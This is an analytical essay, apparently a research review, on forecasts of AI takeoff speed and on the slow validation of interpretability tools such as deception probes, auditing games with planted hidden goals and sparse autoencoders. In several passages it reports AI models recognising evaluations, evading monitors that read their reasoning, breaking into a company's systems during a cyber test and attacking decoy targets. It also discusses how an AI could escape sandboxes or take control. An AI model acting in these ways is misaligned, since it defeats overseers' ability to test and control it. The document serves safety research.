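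The new model also produces fewer extremely short or long takeoffs. AI 2027 kept computing power constant, so a run in which progress slowed could take a century or more to reach ASI. In the new model, a company with a slow takeoff can wait for more chips. AI Futures Project still thinks the model underestimates the chance of a takeoff shorter than ten years, because AI in the model does not help make those chips.

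The comparison shows that AI 2027's pace needs either a higher taste slope than Lifland's central estimate or faster progress from some factor the model omits, but it doesn't rule that pace out. Kokotajlo thought the slope was higher, and both he and Lifland believed to some extent that the model omits such a factor.

### The August 2026 revisions

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) corrected an omission that had made takeoff too fast. In the original model, AI improved as soon as anyone found a better algorithm. The revised model simulates the training run of the leading AI, so a new algorithm has no effect on AI capabilities until a company trains an AI with it. The change made takeoff somewhat slower with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's inputs and reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff. Davidson and Houlden had tested a cruder allowance for retraining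 and found that it made little difference to their results.

Lifland partly offset this by raising his estimates for research taste. He relied on a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, a new organisation that tests AI's research taste. The evaluation also influenced Brendan Halstead, who published his own inputs for the first time. Kokotajlo left his estimates unchanged because they were already as high or higher.

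The last two columns of the table below are rough calculations from Lifland's December values. They use a β of 0.315 for every forecaster, although the forecasters' own values may differ.

| Median inputs | Taste slope | Best researcher's taste relative to the median's | Approximate m | Each doubling, from taste alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 20% longer than the last |
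| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3.0 | about 4 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

On these figures, the three forecasters' estimates all fall close to the line between acceleration and slowdown, but not all on the same side. Modest changes in poorly measured inputs can therefore move the central case from one to the other. None of the four cases comes near AI 2027's 30% reduction with each doubling.

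P-Zero's preliminary results suggest that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 already matches expert humans at research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. Halstead took this as a sign that the AC might come sooner, since human-level coding may be near if human-level taste is. The result could also mean a shorter second stage, because if AI's taste is already close to that of good researchers when it finishes automating coding, people won't direct the research for long afterwards. However, P-Zero had not published the evaluation by August, and the hardest part of taste may be judging research whose value nobody can quickly check.

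Halstead also adjusted the length of takeoff, which he measures from AC to TED-AI. He set a minimum of six months in a quarter of runs, which removes about a quarter of the takeoffs that would otherwise have been shorter. He did this because real research has more steps than the model includes, and some of them may have to happen in sequence. The modellers had overlooked retraining, for example, and he suspects there are other missing steps.

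At the other end, he capped each run at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. The caps stand in for AI's help with hardware and chip production, which he thinks would make a takeoff of five years or more quite unlikely. They halve the share of runs longer than five years. Both adjustments are blunt, but unlike a single shift of the median, they account separately for unknown delays, which should mostly lengthen the shortest takeoffs, and for hardware progress the model leaves out, which should mostly shorten the longest.

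Since August, the forecasters have made all their forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes any time gained through regulation or a voluntary pause. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for government action and other non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed no such slowdowns. Older forecasts are therefore not strictly comparable with those made since August.

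### When the AC arrives

The start of the interval depends heavily on how one extrapolates time horizons. Kwa criticises the AI Futures Model on this point in his note presenting METR's simpler 8-parameter model. One input sets whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier or harder, and Kwa found that changing it could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. He thinks nobody can define time horizon well enough to determine that input.

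Kokotajlo's tests support the criticism. In December, replacing faster-than-exponential growth with a steady exponential delayed his AC date by five years, to 2034. Also using a more recent doubling time of about four months brought it forward to 2030. The required horizon is also very uncertain. In April, Kokotajlo put it at one year at an 80% success rate, while Lifland put it at 125 years. This disagreement moved the AC date by only 14 months, because the horizon was growing so quickly by then in the model.

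Kwa's model doesn't use time horizons. In its median run, AI research passes 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high, even though AI never fully automates the work. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it, but this conclusion doesn't address how long takeoff would last.

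AI Futures Project now prefers to use coding uplift to estimate when the AC will arrive. In a simple version of this method, Lifland and colleagues subtract 1 from the uplift, leaving only the gain from AI, and assume that this excess grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that the excess doubled every five months, and guessed that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months.

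The evidence on present uplift is inconsistent. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4, but an earlier METR study found that people can easily overestimate how much AI helps them. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all the labour in AI research, which probably implies a higher figure for coding alone.

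Keeping Kokotajlo's other inputs, the choice of present uplift moves the AC by more than two and a half years:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Time to an uplift of 20 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (METR study, low end) | 44 months | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 (METR study, high end) | 33 months | spring 2029 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 21 months | spring 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic survey) | 13 months | autumn 2027 |

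The doubling time is no more certain. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthen this to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think the excess is growing more slowly. If respondents always exaggerate to the same degree, this would affect the level of uplift much more than its growth rate, so the surveys may be better evidence for the growth rate than for the level.

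The project also added a method that extrapolates AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo got about the same date for the AC from uplift, revenue and time horizons, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

### The 2026 forecasts

The forecast dates moved earlier during 2026. In April, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. The main reason was faster progress in coding agents, though small changes to Kokotajlo's takeoff inputs also made his forecast takeoff slightly faster. Timelines shortened slightly again in August, when Halstead gave a 60% chance of an AC by January 2030 and 80% by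 January 2035, lower than the model's figures of about 70% and 90%.

A larger change came on 10 November 2026, when AI Futures Project published its next update, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were now overreacting. He disagreed with the project and put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would still be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed progress.

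The interval may also be shorter if it starts earlier. Among the December model's runs that reached an SC in 2027, 35% had a stronger feedback loop from taste than AI 2027 did, about twice the share among all runs. Some inputs increase AI's help with research both before and after the SC, and the modellers assumed that when coding improves quickly, taste tends to as well.

Kokotajlo was not sure that this correlation is right. If the AC came much later, companies would have accumulated vast numbers of chips by then, and the first methods to reach it might use those chips inefficiently. AI could then find large improvements very quickly. In that case, people would have more time to prepare before the AC arrived, but perhaps less time between the AC and ASI.

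## Which AI counts as able to do research, and which as dangerous?

AI 2027's takeoff forecast puts the time from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher at 0.3 years (about 4 months), and the time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence at about 13 months. The choice of endpoint alone therefore changes the estimate by a factor of more than three. Switching to the AI Futures Model, with roughly the same start and endpoint, multiplies the 13 months by 1.4 using Kokotajlo's own view, or by 4.6 using the model's output with Lifland's inputs. The choice of milestones thus matters about as much as the choice of model. Under some AI companies' own definitions of "dangerous", the interval is negative, meaning that AI becomes dangerous before it can do research.

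### AI that can do research

The least demanding starting point is AI that carries out experiments people assign to it. OpenAI claims to have this already. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announces an "automated research intern", defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

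OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of two- to four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. OpenAI warned that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Agents that fail about two-thirds of four- to eight-hour tasks when working alone can hardly be trusted with several days' work, so the September claim depends heavily on the qualifier "under human direction".

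An Automated Coder (AC) must be much more capable than the intern, because it replaces a project's whole coding staff. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35% of assignments to launch them and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. Starting the interval at the intern instead of the AC adds the time until the AC arrives, which was about 20 months on Kokotajlo's August inputs. That is longer than his estimate for the time from AC to ASI.

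OpenAI's next target, an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, probably falls between AC and SAR. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions, which takes research taste. But the system could qualify even if its questions were mediocre, whereas an SAR needs the taste of a top researcher. OpenAI also expects the system to work under human supervision.

Anthropic measures the same transition with an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the level is uncertain. The share is also a poor measure of uplift. If AI did 26% of the research in no time and gave no help with the rest, research would be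 only 1.35 times as fast under Kwa's formula. The rapid rise is more striking than the level, though a change in how the models rate work could account for some of it.

### What interpretability research needs

Much interpretability work consists of running experiments. A researcher records the activity inside a model, alters some of it, checks whether the behaviour changes, and repeats this over thousands of prompts. An AC could do all of that once someone told it what to look for, and today's agents can probably do some of it. Since the experiments tend to need little compute, extra coding labour should also help more here than in research that depends on large training runs.

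Choosing what to look for is harder. Suppose a pattern appears whenever a model lies in a set of test prompts. The pattern might represent lying, or something else those prompts share, such as an odd instruction. An AC would competently run any control experiment it was given, but a person would have to think of the right one. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master running experiments before choosing them, partly because code is easier to grade. Choosing experiments seems especially hard in interpretability, because a wrong explanation can fit every example the researcher has collected.

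OpenAI's researchers report a similar division of labour. Those who worked on pretraining, the main stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the company's September model. For its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers responsible for later training and for safety monitoring, whose work is the closest of these to interpretability, still credited people with every idea they named for both models.

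Some researchers told OpenAI that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people must review closely before building on it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take substantial work to correct. This is a serious weakness in a field whose findings are supposed to support safety decisions. The weakness may be temporary, though. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead at generating ideas for much longer.

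AC-level skill is therefore enough to let human interpretability researchers run many more experiments. To run a research programme without them, AI needs judgement closer to an SAR's. It probably doesn't need the taste of the very best researcher, since ordinary researchers also contribute to the field. A large automated effort could therefore probably start somewhere between AC and SAR.

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. This is likely to be true of coding but is less certain of research judgement. Someone trying to make training more efficient can measure whether an idea worked, and an AI could learn good judgement from many such results. Interpretability offers fewer clear results to learn from. If AI's judgement in interpretability lagged its judgement in the rest of AI research by even a few months, a one-year interval between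 research-capable and dangerous AI would leave considerably less time for useful safety research.

### AI that is dangerous

Developers' safety policies define dangerous AI most precisely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the Critical level if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind. OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models even during development.

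| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Without human help, finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them; or plans and carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full process of making a biological threat without human help |
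| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk in a similar way. Its CB-1 threshold, which its models have reached, covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that neither model had crossed CB-2, although it thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

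AI could be counted as dangerous once it enables severe misuse. Thousands of deaths would be a catastrophe even if a person directed the AI, and companies already test for the abilities such misuse requires. But severe misuse is far short of humanity losing control of its future, which is what many people who worry about takeoff have in mind.

A misaligned AI that deceives its developers is closer to what interpretability is meant to detect. Once an AI can mislead the people who test it, good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence that it is safe. In the AI 2027 scenario, this happens at about SAR level, six months after the SC. OpenAI's framework has no comparable threshold. It lists hiding abilities during tests and undermining safeguards as "research categories", a label for risks that do not yet meet its criteria for close tracking.

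There are early signs of the abilities involved. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising evaluations, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Discussing the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects this kind of monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most, but he accepts that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. The reported results are evidence of what the model can do and don't show that it has a hidden aim.

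The most demanding definition of dangerous AI is AI that could take control. Davidson thinks AI could very likely do so once it can replace all human cognitive work, which puts the threshold near TED-AI. Someone who thinks people could still contain such an AI might set the threshold at ASI instead. Research skill alone might not be enough for a takeover, since persuasion and strategy presumably matter too. But an SAR left to improve itself could acquire those skills within months, so people might lose their last good chance to intervene well before a takeover was possible.

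OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement reflects this last concern. The stated risk is that AI research goes too fast for oversight to keep up, which might endanger human control of the AI. By this threshold, the AI that can do research is also the dangerous one, so anyone who measures the interval from SAR gets zero under any takeoff model.

The two ways of reaching that level also correspond to different stages of AI ability. A superhuman research scientist is much like an SAR, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expect an SC to bring progress to about five times the 2024 pace. The match is imperfect because their uplift excludes growth in computing power and OpenAI's criterion does not. OpenAI also requires the pace to last for several months, and AI 2027 gives only 0.3 years from SC to SAR, so the SAR might well arrive before the company could confirm that it had met the criterion.

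A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that about three years of progress could accumulate before this criterion applied. That much progress would take seven months at five times the normal pace; three months would give 15 months of progress. The post is right that the criterion is hard to apply, because OpenAI has not specified what "several" means or how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent. It also complains that self-improvement was the only tracked risk for which OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 cited no outside evaluators. It proposes halting when an independent body finds that AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take people two months. That would be clearer, but someone would first have to build a reliable test from such long tasks.

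According to the same post, Anthropic used a threshold of twice the normal pace, while OpenAI used five times. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic would put the company close to its threshold if the estimate and the threshold measure the same thing, or slightly below it if only AI's contribution counts.

### The published figures side by side

The table collects the main medians from the takeoff models. The last column gives the fairest available comparison for each.

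| Start and finish | Forecast | Median | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | Kokotajlo and Lifland | 0.3 years | Yes, with FutureSearch |
| SC to SAR | FutureSearch's forecasters | 0.55 years | Yes, with Kokotajlo and Lifland |
| SC to ASI | Kokotajlo and Lifland | 13 months | Only roughly, with AC to ASI |
| AC to TED-AI | Lifland's own view | 1.25 years | No |
| AC to ASI | AI Futures Project's model, Lifland's inputs | about 5 years | Yes, with the other AC to ASI figures |
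| AC to ASI | Lifland's own view | 2 years | Yes, with the other AC to ASI figures |
| AC to ASI | Kokotajlo's own view | 1.5 years | Yes, with the other AC to ASI figures |
| 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Davidson's simulation | 2.9 years | No |
| 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | Davidson's simulation | 4.3 years | No |

The AI Futures figures in the table date from around December 2025. The three AC-to-ASI figures use the same milestones, but two are the forecasters' own adjusted views rather than the model's output.

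The time from superhuman coder (SC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is only roughly comparable to the time from automated coder (AC) to ASI, because AC is a lower bar than SC and only the AI Futures Model lets the company add chips. The different starting points don't explain the whole gap, since only 38% of the AI Futures Model's runs from SC to ASI were at least as fast as AI 2027's median.

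Davidson's estimate of 4.3 years is about 14 times AI 2027's 0.3 years, but the two start from different levels of capability. Both end at about the same point, when AI can do all of AI research. Davidson starts when AI can do a fifth of that research, while AI 2027 starts with a superhuman coder (SC), an AI that already does the coding better and faster than anyone. Most of Davidson's 4.3 years come before an SC would exist, so both estimates could be right.

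None of the figures starts at the point between AC and SAR where AI could direct interpretability research itself. AI 2027's median times for the stages from SAR to ASI add up to about five and a half months, and its median dates for SAR and ASI are nine months apart. Neither figure is a true median for the whole period, but both are well below 13 months. If interpretability research needs SAR-level judgement, AI 2027 implies well under a year to use that judgement, even if AI only becomes dangerous at ASI.

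### When the danger comes before the research

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to generalise from these strong results.

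If Critical cyber ability counts as dangerous and OpenAI's automated AI researcher counts as able to do research, dangerous AI came about 18 months before research-capable AI would, assuming OpenAI meets its target of March 2028. A delay would make the interval more negative, and early success would bring it closer to zero.

| Research milestone | Dangerous ability | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern, claimed 6 September 2026 | Critical cyber, named 1 September 2026 | About zero |
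| High self-improvement, November 2026 | High cyber, February 2026 | About −9 months |
| Automated AI researcher, target March 2028 | Critical cyber, named 1 September 2026 | About −18 months |

The five days between the two September announcements do not measure the time between the two capabilities, because OpenAI had preliminary evidence of Astra's cyber abilities by 7 August and has not said when its agents first qualified as interns.

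A comparison at the High level is fairer in one respect, because both milestones come from one company's framework. In February 2026, OpenAI first deployed a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Nine months later, in November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first released model at the High level for self-improvement. The gap would be shorter if an internal model reached that level sooner, which may have happened. In a small poll, OpenAI asked 28 researchers to choose between its newest internal model and a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model, and 27 chose the newest model. The question closely resembled the definition of High for self-improvement.

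The interval is different for other dangers. In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High but not Critical for biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz doubts that it should be rated Critical there, though he is not confident. If the danger is a novel biological weapon, then by OpenAI's assessment the interval had not ended by November, and it is still unknown whether it will be positive or negative. If the danger is help for novices with known weapons, it has already arrived, and the interval is negative for any starting point later than the intern.

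These thresholds describe what a model could do without safeguards, so a model can cross one without causing harm. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release and restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. In tests of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Further layers of protection are supposed to catch the rest. One could reasonably call AI dangerous only once such safeguards fail or a developer without them builds an equally capable model. That definition would move the date later, but takeoff models could not predict it.

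The definitions may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI's November system card still used the High and Critical levels, but future thresholds might place the same model at a different level. That would change the measured interval even if AI were advancing at the same speed.

### Do misuse thresholds matter for interpretability?

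One objection is that the interval should end with AI that deceives its developers or could take control, because interpretability is mainly meant to find out whether an AI is misaligned. Understanding a model's hidden aims would not stop criminals from using an obedient model to attack a power company. On this view, the negative intervals above are irrelevant.

For biological misuse, the objection is mostly right. The harm depends mainly on whether a person can get the help, and refusals, access limits and ordinary security directly restrict that. The separation is not complete, though, because tools that read a model's internal activity can also detect misuse. OpenAI added "activation classifiers" to GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse, and similar classifiers could presumably detect biological requests.

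Cyber ability is more closely tied to misalignment. OpenAI's plan for Astra covers both attackers who use the model and unauthorised actions the model takes without a malicious user. OpenAI warns in its framework that a sufficiently autonomous model with strong cyber skills might get past the sandboxes and monitors it relies on to control every other risk. A model that can't break out of a test environment is safer to study, even if its aims are bad.

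Something like this had already happened in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, so AI that had not been rated Critical carried out the break-in. OpenAI later added decoy targets to the hardest tasks of the same evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried.

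Astra's result somewhat supports the objection, since the more capable model behaved better. A cyber threshold measures only ability, which is separate from inclination. But researchers have to infer inclination from tests, and OpenAI later found that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more awareness of being evaluated, which makes such tests harder to trust. If a model never attacks the decoys, interpretability is one of the few ways to check whether it has good aims or has merely recognised them as decoys.

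The Critical cyber threshold is therefore a poor end point for interpretability as a whole, because people can go on studying models after it and the forecasts for deception and takeover still leave time. Using AI to study models does become riskier after the threshold. An automated interpretability programme would run many capable agents with access to model internals, and after September 2026 the most capable agents available to OpenAI for that work could also break into well-defended systems.

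## How long does it take to validate an interpretability finding?

Checking one interpretability finding on one model takes a few days to a few months. Showing that a method works on models nobody has examined yet takes years, and nobody has yet managed it for deception. Researchers seldom record how long their tests took, so readers mostly have to infer durations from publication and release dates. The gaps between those dates include months when nobody was working on the problem.

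In the earlier example, researchers find an internal signal that seems to show when a model is deceiving its user. To validate it, they have to reproduce the result, alter the signal, try it on models with a known secret, count its errors on unseen cases, compare it with simpler methods and repeat the tests on the next model. A company that wants to act on the signal then has to decide how many errors it can tolerate.

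### Reproducing the signal and changing it

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a detector of this kind, called a linear probe, in early 2025. The probe multiplies each number in a model's internal activity by a weight, adds the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Researchers set the weights using examples of honest and deceptive behaviour. Apollo reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

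In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the published code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies at the same false-alarm rate. It missed about 27%, whereas the original figure implied at most 4%.

The correction came out in June 2026, about 16 months after the original result. Rerunning a probe from published code probably takes days or weeks, so most of that time was presumably spent waiting.

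A signal that reliably accompanies deception might not help cause it. Researchers can test this by strengthening or suppressing the signal. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a version of Claude in which researchers amplified the internal signal for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model kept bringing up the bridge, even in unrelated conversations.

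Anthropic has used the same technique in safety tests before releasing models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, showed modestly more of some kinds of misaligned behaviour when Anthropic suppressed signals that the model recognised it was being tested, according to system card passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. In a similar test of Claude Opus 4.7 two months later, deceptive behaviour rose by more than it had in earlier models, according to AllThings.How's account of that model's system card. Anthropic said the result needed further work and that it had not fully resolved the matter before release.

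The gap between the two releases suggests that a company with its tools ready can repeat an intervention on a new model in under two months. Understanding the result evidently took longer. The test shows that the signal affects behaviour, but suppressing it might also disturb something else in the model, so the researchers still have to check that they have labelled the signal correctly.

### Models with a planted secret

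Researchers can measure a detector's accuracy only on cases where someone knows the right answer. In 2025, Anthropic created such a case with an auditing game. One team trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it, and other teams tried to discover the goal. Amodei reports that several teams succeeded and that some of them made good use of interpretability tools, but he does not say how long they took.

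Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, explains why such games are hard to use for measurement. A person can play only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Auditors also differ in skill, and there are too few experts for meaningful statistics. Anthropic says audits of real models take a lot of researchers' time, but again gives no figure. It later released an open copy of the game's model for outsiders to study, at least seven months after Amodei described the original exercise.

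AI auditors can repeat the same auditing game any number of times. Anthropic's investigator agent, which could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. A second agent wrote tests for specified behaviours, and 88% of its attempts distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

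These results may somewhat overstate the investigator's ability, since Anthropic had also used the auditing game to develop it. When Anthropic released Petri, a successor to these agents, it said it had been building automated auditors over the past year. This is one of the few development times on record, and it covers building the tools rather than validating their findings.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) later tested whole audits in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person and an auditing agent worked together to examine five models. They identified all three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and cleared both benign ones. However, the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, and two benign models are too few to measure the false-alarm rate. A method that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter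 of the time.

It is also hard to know whether a model trained to lie is really lying. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. It might believe the claim or produce the words as a reflex, and either way it would not be saying something it thinks is false. They surveyed seven families of test models and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. If a detector fails on such a model, the problem may be the test rather than the detector.

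*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) concludes that researchers do not yet have the examples they would need to test a detector of strategic deception. It compares the problem to interpreting the behaviour of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. To find out, one has to see how it behaves when the owner is sceptical. Language models are harder to test this way because they readily play roles, and because changing a prompt can change what the model believes as well as what it says.

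Cooney and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning. One model believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly, which is good evidence that it is lying. This method works only for lies that researchers can already detect somewhere, and a model that never wrote down its hidden belief would not qualify as a test case.

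The team used Claude Opus 4.7 to write training questions for these models. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and the paper appeared in June, so building the final test models and trying the detectors on them probably took less than three months. This inference would be wrong if the institute had early access to Opus 4.7. The survey and planning could have started much earlier.

The detectors did badly on the models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues score them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. When researchers told models to lie, the detectors' median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to lie, the three detectors that rely on internal activity or on the probabilities of the model's words scored between 0.50 and 0.65. An AI judge that read the written reasoning scored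 0.82, but partly because the researchers had chosen models that revealed their secrets in that reasoning.

### Unseen cases and simpler methods

A probe trained on one kind of lie may recognise only that kind. To test for this, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on replies from models instructed to deceive the user about simple facts, then scores them on three other kinds of lying. Labelled examples of all three kinds exist for only one of the four model families in the test. For Google's Gemma family, examples of only one kind exist. A team that wanted to test its probe on all three kinds in the other families would first have to create the missing data.

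Behaviour that resembles deception can cause false alarms. In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model internally conflated role-play with deception. A signal with this problem might score well on a test of plain lies and plain truths, but raise a false alarm whenever a user asks for a villain's dialogue.

Even an accurate signal is of little use if a method that takes less work does as well. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of about 11,600 investigations. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

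| Tools | Success rate across all models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes varied opening text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI prompts the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had then received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the investigator, which might ignore the evidence or fail to distinguish it from noise.

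This may explain why interpretability looked better in the auditing game, where Anthropic found it was one of the most important factors in winning. The game's model had also learned from documents, and *AuditBench* suggests that such models are the easiest to audit. Successfully auditing one model with a planted aim is therefore weak evidence that an audit would work on a model that acquired a bad aim in some other way.

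The *AuditBench* investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, four months before the paper came out. The thousands of investigations must have taken place within those four months. People could not have done them nearly so quickly, so the pace of recent validation work does not depend entirely on how fast people work.

### Sparse autoencoders

The history of sparse autoencoders shows how long it can take to compare a promising method with simple alternatives. A language model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It rewrites the model's activity at some point as a combination of "features", of which only a few are active at once:

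f = g(A × h + a)

ĥ = B × f + b

Here h is the list of numbers describing the model's activity, f is the much longer list of features, and ĥ is the SAE's attempt to reconstruct h from them. A, B, a and b are learned, and g sets weak features to zero. Training reduces the following total:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term measures whether the features match the concepts the model uses. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

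Two research groups published prominent results with SAEs in the autumn of 2023, and the features often seemed easy to understand. Amodei writes that Anthropic later found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, although he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was also enthusiastic, and in an early progress update it named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals.

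In early 2025 the same team reported disappointing results from using SAEs to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks that the detectors had not seen in training. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, while detectors based on a single SAE feature did clearly worse. Detectors that combined about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but less well on the new ones, where the team had expected SAEs to have an advantage.

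Retraining the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team lowered the priority of SAE research, partly because other groups had reported similar results around the same time, but it found SAEs useful for spotting flaws in data. For example, one feature responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team corrected such flaws before comparing the SAEs with the linear probe. This probably helped the probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

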